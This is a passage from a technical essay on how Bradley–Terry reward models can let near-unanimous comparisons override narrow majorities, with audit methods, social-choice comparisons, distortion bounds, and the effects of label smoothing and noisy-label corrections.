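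*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates the votes this way in an audit of HelpSteer3, another Nvidia dataset. The audit groups pairs by how strongly some annotators preferred one response, then checks how often another annotator's withheld vote was for the same response. It tests annotators, not a reward model, but the same design works for a reward model if you compare the model's choice, rather than the first annotators' choice, with the withheld votes.

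If all the pairs in a range have true win rate p, and the model reverses a share s of them, it should agree with a withheld vote with probability

p − s(2p − 1).

On pairs where 95% of voters agree, a model with no reversals matches 95% of withheld votes, and one that reverses a fifth of the pairs matches 77%. On pairs where 55% agree, the two models match 55% and 53%. Even with 2,500 withheld votes, the standard error is one percentage point, so this two-point difference is only just detectable. An audit with a few hundred votes on closely split pairs could miss a fairly high rate of reversals.

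There appears to be no published study that measures reversals by win rate in a deployed reward model. The closest evidence, from Zhang and colleagues, concerns the size of reward gaps and not their direction. They trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested each on 500 held-out pairs. When training used majority labels, the MultiPref model gave its favoured response an average win probability of 79% on pairs where annotators agreed. Training on all the individual votes lowered this to 67%. (For HelpSteer2, the figures were 75% and 72%.)

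Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a small reward gap could identify divided pairs, where annotators had strong preferences on both sides. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed. A useless signal scores 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whether they trained on majority labels or on all the votes, so the gaps were if anything slightly larger on divided pairs. An auditor therefore can't find divided pairs by looking for small reward gaps, and a model may be confident about a pair that splits its annotators. We can't tell from these results how often the model sides with the minority, because the accuracy figures (65–68% against individual votes) combine divided and agreed pairs.

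### 4. Refit with less weight on lopsided pairs

The next step is to refit the model with the same data and settings, but cap the win rates of lopsided pairs or reduce their weight in the loss, and then list the contested pairs whose verdict changes. Capping and reweighting affect the fit differently, as a later section explains. In the three-question example, reducing the insomnia pair's weight by more than half restores the tax majority.

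Reducing the bread pair's weight to less than half has the same effect, although its win rate is only 80%. So a changed verdict shows that the fit depended on the reweighted pairs, but not that it depended on them because they were nearly unanimous. As a control, one can reduce the weight of an equally large set of pairs with moderate win rates and count the changes again. If lopsided pairs are the cause, reweighting them should restore more majorities than reweighting the moderate pairs.

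The direction of the changes is also informative. If the two fits differ only by chance, about as many verdicts should move away from the majority as towards it. If 60 out of 100 changed verdicts moved towards the majority, the result would be two standard errors from an even split, provided that the pairs are independent and the majorities are correct.

With a large network, I would start by freezing the features and refitting only the last layer. A small penalty on large weights gives this fit a single best solution, so the random seed can't cause any changes. I would then retrain the whole network to see whether the same verdicts change when the features are trained too.

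It is also possible to estimate the effect of each comparison without refitting. With fixed features, increasing the weight of comparison k by a small fraction w changes the reward gap of pair c by approximately

w × d(c) · H⁻¹ g(k).

Here g(k) is k's pull and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. In the three-question example, 10% more weight on the insomnia pair lowers the tax gap by 0.012, and 10% more on the bread pair lowers it by 0.011. The estimate is less accurate for large changes. It implies that the insomnia pair's weight must fall by about 70% to restore the tax majority, but a reduction of just over 50% is enough.

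*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of estimate to leaderboards that rank language models with Bradley–Terry. The method starts with two closely ranked models, estimates how removing each vote would change the gap between them, then removes the most influential votes and refits. Because it refits exactly, any change it finds is real, but it can miss others. Checking about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a laptop-class processor.

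| Leaderboard, judged by people | Votes removed to change the top model | Total votes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moved it from second place to first. Upsets matter so much because a less likely result pulls harder on a model's reward. If the fit gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its reward down with strength 0.95, while a win pulls it up with strength only 0.05. Each dissenting vote in a lopsided comparison has far more influence than each majority vote, so an audit should check that the dissents are genuine.

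Huang and colleagues found that rankings change most easily when the two scores are close, so the Chatbot Arena result reflects the near-tie at the top as much as the fitting method. They suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions. Their test measures fragility rather than reversals, because it doesn't compare the ranking with head-to-head majorities. For an audit, it lists the votes most worth checking.

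### 5. Test whether the changed verdicts share a feature

If lopsided pairs cause reversals through shared features, the original model's verdicts on the changed pairs should err in the same direction. In the three-question example, the warmer response wins the insomnia pair, so the fit should wrongly favour warmer responses on contested pairs. If the original model favoured the warmer response in only half of the changed pairs, warmth would be a poor explanation.

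One can look for such a pattern by measuring a few interpretable features of every response, such as its length, formatting, whether it refuses the request and whether it agrees with the user. Features that often divide people are a good place to start. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of divided pairs and found that differences in length or detail contributed to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, respectively. In MultiPref, disagreement about which of two refusals was better contributed to 20%.

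For each feature, the auditor compares two numbers: how strongly the lopsided pairs favour it, and how often the original model favoured it in the contested verdicts that changed. Some overlap will occur by chance, because many features are correlated and some topics have more contested pairs than others. A permutation test can account for this. It shuffles the "changed" marks among contested pairs within each topic thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data show an equally strong pattern. (The HelpSteer3 audit uses 10,000 such shuffles within topic areas to test its own association.)

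Simple features may miss the cause, since a reward model's hidden state has thousands of dimensions. The influence formula covers all of them and accounts for the distance between representations. The auditor can add up the estimated effects of every lopsided pair on a contested pair to predict whether reducing the lopsided pairs' weight should help or hurt the contested pair's majority. If these predictions match the changes in the refit, the auditor can read the lopsided pairs with the largest effects and look for what they have in common.

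An auditor can also edit the two tax answers to be equally warm. If the contested verdict then changes back, the reward depends on warmth. This doesn't show where the model learned that preference, so the refit is still necessary.

### 6. Rule out other explanations

A model can contradict a recorded majority because the labels are noisy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, without showing them their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time, which is what one would expect if everyone shared the same preferences and random mistakes turned unanimity into 80% win rates. The rate was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

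The sample is small, and some people may have changed their minds, but repeated votes are useful for any pair that an audit flags. Random mistakes that are equally likely in both directions move a win rate closer to 50% without changing the majority. Mistakes in one direction can change the majority, for instance if many annotators overlook an error in a long, confident answer, and then the reward model may be right and the recorded majority wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that errors in the responses contributed to 14% of sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, so such errors won't explain most contested pairs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring each annotator's inconsistency and shows that it varies across domains, so an audit should estimate it separately for each kind of prompt.

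The model may also lack the features to match the majority. For a linear model, an auditor can test this by fitting to the majority's choices with equal weight on each pair. As Xiao and colleagues note, Ge and colleagues proved that this fit satisfies pairwise majority consistency, so if it contradicts some majorities among the training pairs, no weights can match them all. The auditor can then check whether another set of weights would match more contested majorities without losing lopsided ones.

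Training length can also change verdicts. In the experiments by Kaufmann and colleagues, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model ranked 74.2% of MultiPref test pairs correctly after two passes through the data and 70.9% after three. This drop is over ten times the effect of soft labels on the same test. On a test set of up to 2,000 pairs, it means dozens of verdicts changed for reasons unrelated to the weight on lopsided pairs. Fits being compared therefore need the same training length, and a reversal is more convincing if it appears at several lengths and with several random seeds.

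Even a stable fit has sampling error. Repeating the audit on datasets made by resampling both prompts and annotators shows how much the results depend on which annotators voted on which prompts. Resampling only the votes would understate the uncertainty, because votes from the same annotator tend to be correlated.

### When each pair has only one label

When each pair has one label, near-unanimity can appear only across many similar pairs in which the same kind of response usually wins. Suppose 100 pairs differ by one unit of warmth, and the warmer response wins 95 of the labels. It could be that 95% of people prefer the warmer response in every pair, or that everyone prefers it in 95 pairs and nobody does in the other five. Both cases give the same labels, and if the difference vectors are also the same, the fitted model is the same too.

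With single labels, an auditor can therefore detect a reversal in a group of pairs but not in any one pair. Suppose the more detailed response wins 220 of 400 labels on similar tax questions, but the model usually scores the less detailed one higher. The model's preference is then the reverse of the majority's in that group. The auditor should define such groups by the content of the prompts and responses before looking at the labels. Choosing groups because their labels are evenly split would reintroduce the problem with 3–2 panels.

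Other information can help to find pairs that are likely to be contested. Annotators' ratings of preference strength have some value, since the "slightly better" judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were much less repeatable. Response time was almost useless in MultiPref, where Kaufmann and colleagues found a correlation of −0.05 with agreement, possibly because annotators also spent time writing justifications. Zhang and colleagues trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. These models identified contested pairs better than ordinary models did, with an AUROC of up to 0.65, but still missed many.

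A more reliable method is to collect new votes on the pairs whose verdicts changed in the refit. If the changed verdicts are all real reversals of 55% majorities, the original model's verdicts will match only 45% of the new votes. About 400 votes, spread across these pairs, are enough to distinguish that rate from an even split.

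## When the extra weight on strong agreement is wanted and when it is a fault

If an audit finds that near-unanimous comparisons reversed a narrow majority, the fit is not necessarily at fault. The majority may be due to sampling error, or the votes may be poor evidence of what serves people. Whether to change the fit depends on what the votes measure.

### If everyone is judging the same quality

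Suppose each response has one true quality, and annotators make the independent errors that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Maximum likelihood then uses indirect evidence efficiently. Comparing two equally good responses with a third of the same quality adds half as much information about the gap between the two as comparing them directly. With ten responses of similar quality and equal label counts for every pair, the direct comparison supplies only a fifth of the information about that gap. A 55–45 vote on one pair is therefore weak evidence, and the fit can reasonably rank the pair the other way.

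Lopsided comparisons add the least evidence. If two responses each beat a third 95% of the time, comparing them through the third gives only a tenth as much evidence about which of the two is better as comparing them directly.

This defence also weakens as labels accumulate. If the model is correct, one set of rewards reproduces all the true win rates, so a fit with free rewards and enough labels won't reverse any true majority. A reversal that persists as labels are added is evidence against the model. For example, if the win rates from the twenty-voter example came from different people judging each pair, the mismatch could easily be chance with 20 labels per pair (p = 0.13 in a likelihood-ratio test). With the same win rates and 33 or more labels per pair, the test rejects the model at the 5% level. When rewards depend on shared features, a persistent reversal can also mean that the features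 are inadequate.

### Broad support and safety

A second defence applies even when people disagree. Of the twenty voters, four put B last and only one puts A last, so A has broader support even though B wins the direct vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says that Borda's rule favours such consensus options, and suggests this may be one reason trained models can feel like "the safe average".

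The argument for the extra weight is stronger when a model can't match every majority. Suppose 99% of people prefer the more cautious answer to a question about poisons, 52% prefer the less cautious answer to a question about recipes, and the answers in each pair differ only in caution. No weight on caution can match both majorities. If both pairs have the same number of labels, the Bradley–Terry fit favours caution in both cases, and it would take about 25 such recipe pairs to outweigh the poison pair. If only majorities counted, two recipe pairs would be enough, which surely gives too little weight to a strong consensus on safety.

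But a developer can give strong majorities priority when no available reward function agrees with every majority, without overriding narrow majorities elsewhere. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) propose choosing the reward function that contradicts the fewest labels. In the caution example, it also takes about 25 recipe pairs to outweigh one poison pair under this method. But a reward function that agrees with every majority contradicts the fewest labels, so the method chooses one if it is available. The method needs more data than a standard estimator. For linear rewards, Aouad and colleagues prove that its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for a standard estimator.

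The safety argument also assumes that near-unanimous comparisons concern important matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that correcting an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice would both win nearly 100% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large.

### Headcounts and stakes

A win rate records how many people prefer a response, not how much they care. Suppose everyone votes for the response that is better for them:

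| What people gain or lose if the model gives a instead of b | Win rate of a | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone gains 1 | 100% | +1 |
| 55% gain 1, 45% lose 20 | 55% | −8.45 |
| 55% gain 20, 45% lose 1 | 55% | +10.55 |

The unanimous pair has the largest target reward gap, although it has the least at stake. The other two pairs look identical in the data, but following the majority does harm in the second row and a lot of good in the third. If fitting the unanimous pair makes the model reverse the majority's preference on one of these pairs, the reversal helps people in the second row and hurts them in the third.

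When individuals choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, their choices partly show how strongly they feel, because people who care more choose more consistently. But this effect soon levels off. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of users value an option at 1 and the other 30% value it at −M. However large M becomes, the option still wins just over 51% of comparisons, so both the fit and a simple majority count rank it higher even when its average value is negative.

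For linear rewards and normally distributed difference vectors, Aouad and colleagues also derive how much each person influences the direction of the fitted weights. By their formula, someone whose reward gaps are typically around 10 has only about 1.9 times the influence of someone whose gaps are around 1. (The article says that the influence of the most decided people falls to zero, but in the formula it approaches a positive limit.)

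Borda's rule might measure intensity in another way, by counting the places each voter puts between two responses. If every place represented the same amount of utility, A would be better on average for the twenty voters and the reversal would be right. But the number of places depends on which other responses the developer happened to include, and those may be unrelated to the stakes.

Majority rule is easier to justify when stakes are balanced. Aouad and colleagues prove that if individual utilities are spread symmetrically around their average, the majority on each pair prefers the response with the higher average utility, but the Bradley–Terry fit can still get the order wrong. They also tested their method on simulated personas modelled on real users, without imposing symmetry. Its results differed from the population's average preferences on 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% for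 the standard fit.

The alternative is to measure intensity directly. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only choices between responses can always find the model that a developer would most prefer. They asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better response in each pair, collecting over 25,000 judgements. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. Part of this advantage is expected, since only the first model was trained on amounts. The annotators also paid nothing, so the amounts only record what they said they would pay. To make annotators comparable, the researchers divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which also removes any real difference in how much people care overall.

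### How much average utility a fit can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how badly preference training can serve a divided population. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses a over b with probability σ(s(u(a) − u(b))), where s measures how sharply choices respond to utility. (They call this number β, but we already used β for the penalty in policy training.) *Distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the learned policy's average utility, given unlimited labels.

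| s | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for the Bradley–Terry fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The third column assumes one comparison per user and many possible responses, and the fourth assumes no limit on how far the policy can move from the base model. The lower bound is (s/2)(1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)), and the upper bound is its square. For large s, the Bradley–Terry fit's distortion is at least about s, twice the distortion that no method can avoid. A true win rate of 99% is possible only if s is at least 4.60, so for populations that can agree this strongly, no method can guarantee a distortion below 2.34.

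The proof of the lower bound uses a small minority with a large stake. Let s = 5, and suppose 2.5% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50–50, although the special response has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other. Each minority member has 100 times as much at stake as a majority member but shifts the win rate only 39 times as much.

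Distortion can be far worse when training has to keep the policy close to the base model. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of the Bradley–Terry fit can then grow exponentially with s. Their construction uses near-unanimous comparisons to reverse a majority. Suppose s = 5, 95% of users value responses a, b and c at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 5% value only b, at 1. Then c beats a 95.8% of the time and b 94.4% of the time. Response a beats b 69% of the time and has nearly four times the average utility. But if people compare c with each of the other two more than 28 times as often as they compare a with b, the fit ranks b above a. This does little harm if the policy can produce c, but if the base model almost never writes c and the policy must stay close to it, training mainly shifts the policy from a to b.

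This example depends on collecting most comparisons on a response that the policy rarely gives. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, show that such a mismatch causes the exponential loss. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips rewards and find that its distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible when the compared responses come from the same distribution as the base model's output. When the two distributions differ, the loss in a representative case is proportional to s times a bound on the log of their ratio, up to logarithmic factors. A developer can therefore avoid the worst cases by collecting comparisons on responses that the model writes.

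Gölz and colleagues find that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion, with or without a limit on how far the policy can move. The method looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in more than half of comparisons. It uses win rates directly and never fits a reward to each response, so comparisons with c can't make the policy favor b over a when c is out of reach. These are worst-case guarantees and don't show that Nash learning serves a typical population better.

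### Should 51% of the votes decide everything?

Hollender and Kraiczy object to majority consistency because of the jump at 50%, which also occurs in some rules that combine rankings. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) compares one such rule, Kemeny's, with a smoother alternative. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that disagrees with voters on the fewest pairs, so any ranking with more than half the weight wins. The squared version minimises the average squared number of disagreements, which gives smaller groups some influence.

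One example ranks six hotels by price and by review score, and the two rankings disagree on ten pairs. If price has 70% of the weight, the squared Kemeny rule follows price on seven of those pairs and reviews on three. Kemeny's rule follows price on all ten, and the Borda order, which a Bradley–Terry fit with free rewards would give, follows price on nine. When the weight on price falls from 51% to 49%, the Borda order changes on two pairs, while Kemeny's rule switches all ten. So the Bradley–Terry fit gives the lower-weighted ranking less influence than its share of the weight, but it avoids the abrupt change of Kemeny's rule.

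If a developer gives helpfulness 51% of the weight and harmlessness 49%, it would be absurd to ignore harmlessness whenever the two conflict. It is less clear whether the same reasoning applies when the weights represent people. Lederer and colleagues accept that following the majority is desirable in elections and when voters are trying to discover a correct ranking. They also quote Young and Levenglick, who in 1978 preferred Kemeny's original rule for collective decisions because it respects head-to-head majorities.

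A majoritarian can add that every rule for ordering two responses must have some vote share at which the order switches. In the twenty-voter example, if the votes on C stay fixed, the Bradley–Terry fit puts B above A only when B wins more than 57.5% of their direct comparisons. This threshold depends on the votes on C, which makes it harder to justify to B's supporters than a threshold of 50%. But in a population with two stable groups, majority rule can make the same 49% lose every time the groups disagree, which is a good reason to consider giving up the single ranking.

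### Keeping the disagreement

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with several weighted ones. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses a and b, the total weight of the reward models that prefer a equals the share of people who do. If 99% of people prefer a, models with 99% of the weight must prefer it too. Each model only has to rank the two responses, so strong agreement doesn't require a large reward gap.

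Three weighted rankings come close to reproducing the twenty voters' preferences: B > A > C (55%), A > B > C (25%), and A > C > B (20%). The only error is that A beats C 100% of the time instead of 95%. If the system picks a ranking at random by weight and gives its top response, users receive B 55% of the time and A 45%. It could instead show both responses, combine them, or choose the ranking that suits a particular user.

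Halpern and colleagues prove that, in general, about 1/(4ε) reward models are enough for a mean squared error of ε. For example, 25 are enough for a typical error of ten percentage points. They prove this by drawing annotators at random and giving each one a reward model, so the error shrinks as more annotators are drawn, as in an opinion poll. Finding an exactly calibrated set of reward models is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known win rates.

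In practice, they train the first model on the vote shares, minimising (p − σ(Δ))². They then train each new model on the remaining error and readjust all the weights. Squared error alone changes how the fit treats near-unanimous pairs, because a pair's gradient is now proportional to (p − σ(Δ))σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) and shrinks as the gap widens. On the twenty votes, a single model fitted this way predicts that B beats A 51.6% of the time, which agrees with the majority. It would still reverse a majority for B below about 53%.

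Halpern and colleagues trained up to eight reward models on each of four datasets. On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four had a lower squared error than any single reward model could achieve if its preferences were scored as predictions of 0% or 100%. Scored this way, a single model has a squared error of 0.20 on a pair with 55% agreement but only 0.0001 on a pair with 99% agreement, so contested pairs account for most of the improvement. This benchmark is weak because a single Bradley–Terry model can also predict 55%. The results show that a few reward models can represent disagreement, but not that the ensemble predicts vote shares better than a single model's probabilities would.

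Many different sets of reward models can match the same win rates, so the models in a set may not correspond to real groups of people. Calibration can also preserve views that a developer would not want to act on, such as those of the 1% who prefer a dangerous answer. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing the most extreme reward models reduces calibration only slightly, and they suggest neutral answers or refusals for highly sensitive questions.

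A system that is told which groups a user belongs to can serve the groups differently. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everyone received the same policy from Nash learning.

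### Questions that decide a case

Whether the extra weight on strong agreement is wanted depends partly on whether annotators are judging one quality or want different things. Annotators checking a proof are judging one quality, so a developer with few labels can accept the Bradley–Terry ranking even when it reverses a narrow majority. With many labels on the pair, the direct majority is better evidence unless annotators share a bias. Annotators comparing general chat responses are less likely to be judging one quality, since Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreements to causes such as underspecified prompts and response style. When a prompt is ambiguous, a clarifying question may serve people better than either answer.

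If everyone has the same stake in a verdict, reversing a 55% majority does average harm per person equal to a tenth of that stake, and reversing a 99% majority does harm equal to almost all of it. About ten wrong verdicts on contested prompts then do as much harm as one on a near-unanimous prompt, so it matters how often contested prompts come up in actual use. Equal stakes are plausible when the choice is between two tones, but not when it is between helping someone and refusing.

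If nobody measured how strongly people held their preferences, a developer can't defend a reversal by saying that the minority cares more, or assume that following the majority maximises average utility. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators estimated that stating an amount made each judgement take only 6–10% longer. Collecting such amounts for the verdicts that changed in an audit would therefore take little extra time, and would show which reversals are worth correcting.

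## What label smoothing changes

A developer who wants to correct some reversals can change the win rates before fitting. Label smoothing does this by moving every win rate towards one half:

p → ε + (1 − 2ε)p, with ε between 0 and ½.

Label smoothing also works when each pair has only one label, in which case the preferred response gets a target of 1 − ε instead of 1. If 95 of 100 similar pairs favour the warmer response, smoothing each label has the same effect as smoothing a 95% win rate, because the loss is linear in the labels.

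| Win rate | Smoothed at ε = 0.1 | Original reward gap | Smoothed reward gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 54% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 74% | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| 95% | 86% | 2.94 | 1.82 |
| 99% | 89.2% | 4.60 | 2.11 |
| 100% | 90% | no finite gap | 2.20 |

Label smoothing shrinks every gap, and the large ones most. A 99% win requires 23 times the gap of a 55% win without smoothing, and 13 times with it. Smoothing also gives a unanimous pair a finite target, so its gap no longer depends on when training stops. This limits how much the pair can change the policy. At β = 0.5, fitting a smoothed unanimous pair exactly multiplies the policy's odds by 81, while fitting an unsmoothed 99% win multiplies them by 9,801.

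*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) writes the smoothed loss for one label as −ln σ(Δ) + εΔ, which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the reward gap Δ. For a pair with win rate p, the penalty averages ε(2p − 1)Δ per label. At ε = 0.1, that is 0.09 per unit of gap for a 95% win rate and 0.01 for a 55% win rate. The gradients at Δ = 0 have the same nine-to-one ratio, so smoothing reduces every initial gradient by the same factor, 1 − 2ε. Smoothing therefore shrinks the reward gaps for near-unanimous comparisons but does not reduce their influence relative to other comparisons at the start of training.

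### Why the order survives with free rewards

With free rewards and equal label counts, smoothing cannot change the ranking. Each item's Borda score is a sum of m − 1 win rates, where m is the number of items. Smoothing turns a score B into

(m − 1)ε + (1 − 2ε)B.

Label smoothing multiplies every Borda score by the same positive number and adds the same constant to each, so the Borda order stays the same. The fitted rewards follow the Borda order before and after smoothing, so their order doesn't change either.

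For the twenty voters, setting ε = 0.1 lowers A's Borda score from 1.40 to 1.32 and B's from 1.35 to 1.28. A's fitted reward falls from 1.99 to 1.42 and B's from 1.91 to 1.36. A's lead in reward shrinks from 0.08 to 0.06, but A still comes first, against the majority's preference.

With three items, smoothing does not change the order, even when the label counts are unequal. It multiplies both terms in the exact test for whether the fit puts A above B by 1 − 2ε, which leaves the sign of the result unchanged. With four items, the order can change. Suppose a beats c in 99% of comparisons, d beats c in 90%, b beats d in 80%, and nobody compares the other pairs. The unsmoothed fit puts a 4.60 above c and b 3.58 above c (2.20 + 1.39, before rounding). At ε = 0.1, a is 2.11 above c and b is 2.56 above c, so b ranks above a. This happens because smoothing shrinks the gap from the 99% result by more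 than half, and shrinks the gaps from the two milder results that support b by less.

### Shared features and heavy smoothing

When rewards come from shared features, smoothing can change the order even if every pair has the same number of labels. Take the three-question example again, with insomnia answers that differ by ℓ units of warmth. At ℓ = 1 the arithmetic is the same as for the twenty voters, so the fit reverses the tax majority at every ε. At ℓ = 1.25, enough smoothing removes the reversal:

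| ε | Prediction for the tax pair at ℓ = 1.25 | Largest ℓ at which the fit reverses the tax majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 49.4% | 1.36 |
| 0.05 | 49.8% | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 50.1% | 1.24 |
| 0.2 | 50.3% | 1.20 |
| close to ½ | just above 50% | 1.16 |

The reversal disappears at ε of about 0.086. But no amount of smoothing helps at lengths between about 0.13 and 1.16, which is most of the range where the reversal occurs.

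The last row has a simple description. When ε is close to ½, every target is close to 50%, and there σ(Δ) is almost a straight line, ½ + Δ/4. Setting the pulls to zero then gives the weights that minimise

Σ n(θ · d − 4(1 − 2ε)(p − ½))².

With heavy smoothing, the fit becomes least squares on win rates. Smoothing further only rescales the weights, so the ranking stops changing. A 99% win has a target 9.8 times as large as that of a 55% win, the same ratio as in Borda's rule, so heavy smoothing still takes margins into account instead of just counting majorities. If each item has its own unconstrained reward and every pair is compared equally often, the result is the Borda order, which the fit already gave without smoothing.

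Smoothing can also create a reversal. Suppose 99% of people prefer an insomnia answer that is one unit warmer, and 85% prefer a bread answer that is one unit more detailed. On a third question, 51% prefer an answer that is one unit warmer but two units less detailed. With equal label counts, the ordinary fit predicts 52% for the third pair, which agrees with its majority. With smoothing at ε = 0.1, the fit predicts 49.6%. The prediction flips because the near-unanimous insomnia pair favors warmth, and smoothing reduces its score gap more than the bread pair's.

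So smoothing changes which narrow majorities the model follows, and how many it restores depends on the dataset.

### Smoothing by confidence

A single ε smooths every pair equally. In *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024) ask which ε would be best for each pair when estimating the true gradient from one label. Without smoothing, the estimate is right on average but noisy, while ε = ½ removes both the noise and the preference. If the true win rate is p, the expected squared error is lowest at ε = 2p(1 − p). This is 0.02 at a 99% win rate, 0.095 at 95% and 0.495 at 55%, so nearly all of the smoothing falls on contested pairs.

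The true win rate is unknown when a pair has one label, so the algorithm groups pairs by the model's confidence, measures how often the labels contradict the model in each group, and uses that rate as the group's ε. With unlimited data, a model that can fit every pair predicts p² + (1 − p)² for a majority of p: 90.5% for a 95% majority, 68% for 80%, and 50.5% for 55%.

These targets reduce noise in the gradient but are worse for narrow majorities, because they replace a margin of p − ½ with 2(p − ½)², which removes most of a small margin. If we fit free rewards to the twenty voters' win rates after this change, A's lead over B grows from 0.08 to about 0.33. A then comes first whenever its win rate over C exceeds 81%, compared with 90% in the ordinary fit.

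In logistic regression tests on simulated data with known probabilities, label smoothing with ε equal to the minority's share gave a lower average test loss than fitting without smoothing. The loss measures how good the probabilities are overall, so it can improve even if the model gets more close calls wrong.

### Three corrections for noisy labels

Two other methods start from similar assumptions about noise and are easy to confuse with smoothing. Suppose annotators' true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but each recorded label is flipped with probability ε. The chance of seeing a preferred to b is then

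(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ).

Here the smoothing formula is applied to the model's prediction, while label smoothing applies it to the data. The two changes have opposite effects on the reward gap.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives label smoothing from the flip model by moving the average outside the logarithm, which gives an upper bound on the flip model's loss. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) repeats the derivation. Applied to DPO, the bound is the loss that Mitchell (2023) named conservative DPO. For a single label, the flip model's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, while the smoothed loss is lowest at a gap of 2.20 when ε = 0.1.

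If labels are flipped at random, smoothing moves the win rate in the wrong direction. A true win rate of 95% with 10% flips produces an observed rate of 86%, and 10% smoothing lowers it further, to 78.8%. Smoothing therefore has to be justified as a way to prevent overconfidence.

**Robust DPO.** Chowdhury and colleagues' own method does undo it. It replaces an observed win rate p by

(p − ε)/(1 − 2ε),

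which turns 86% back into 95%. Averaged over random flips, the resulting loss equals the loss on clean labels. The same correction works for a separate reward model. It has a cost in data: by their bounds, the method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as ordinary DPO on clean data, or 1.6 times at ε = 0.1 and 25 times at ε = 0.4.

This correction moves win rates away from one half, and it can take them past 100%. At ε = 0.1, an observed 95% becomes 106%, and a single label counts as 112.5%. In the flip model, no true win rate could produce an observed rate above 90%, so a 95% pair with many labels is evidence that flips are rarer than 10% on that pair. When the corrected rate exceeds 100%, the loss on the pair has no lower bound, and only other comparisons or a limit on the parameters, which the proofs assume, can stop its gap from growing. The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε), here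 0.125, to each label's pull, however large the gap becomes. Smoothing instead subtracts ε from each label's pull, so the pull reverses once the model gives the chosen response more than a 90% chance.

Christiano and colleagues used a lapse model, which assumes that 10% of answers are random. They reasoned that people make some mistakes even when one option is far better. Half of the random answers would match the true preference anyway, so this is the flip model with ε = 0.05. The predicted win rate can never exceed 95%, which limits the loss from any one upset to −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. For an upset at a gap of 4.60, the gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.99 under the ordinary loss. Under the lapse model it is 0.15, because the upset is probably a mistake.

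The next table uses ε = 0.05 for all three methods. Its last column shows how far A is above B in the fit for the twenty voters.

| Method | Gap at 80% | Gap at 95% | Gap at 100% | A's lead over B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 1.39 | 2.94 | no finite gap | 0.08 |
| Smoothed targets | 1.21 | 2.25 | 2.94 | 0.07 |
| Robust correction | 1.61 | no finite gap | no finite gap, and no lower bound on the loss | 0.10 |
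| Lapse model, 10% random answers | 1.61 | no finite gap | no finite gap | 0.01 |

The robust correction and the lapse model give the same reward gap at an observed win rate of 80%, since under both the true win rate is 83.3%. They differ when the fitted rewards can't match every win rate. The robust correction shifts and rescales Borda scores just as smoothing does. So if its fit is finite, it preserves the order of the rewards when each response has its own free reward and all pairs are compared equally often. The robust correction makes the reversal slightly wider.

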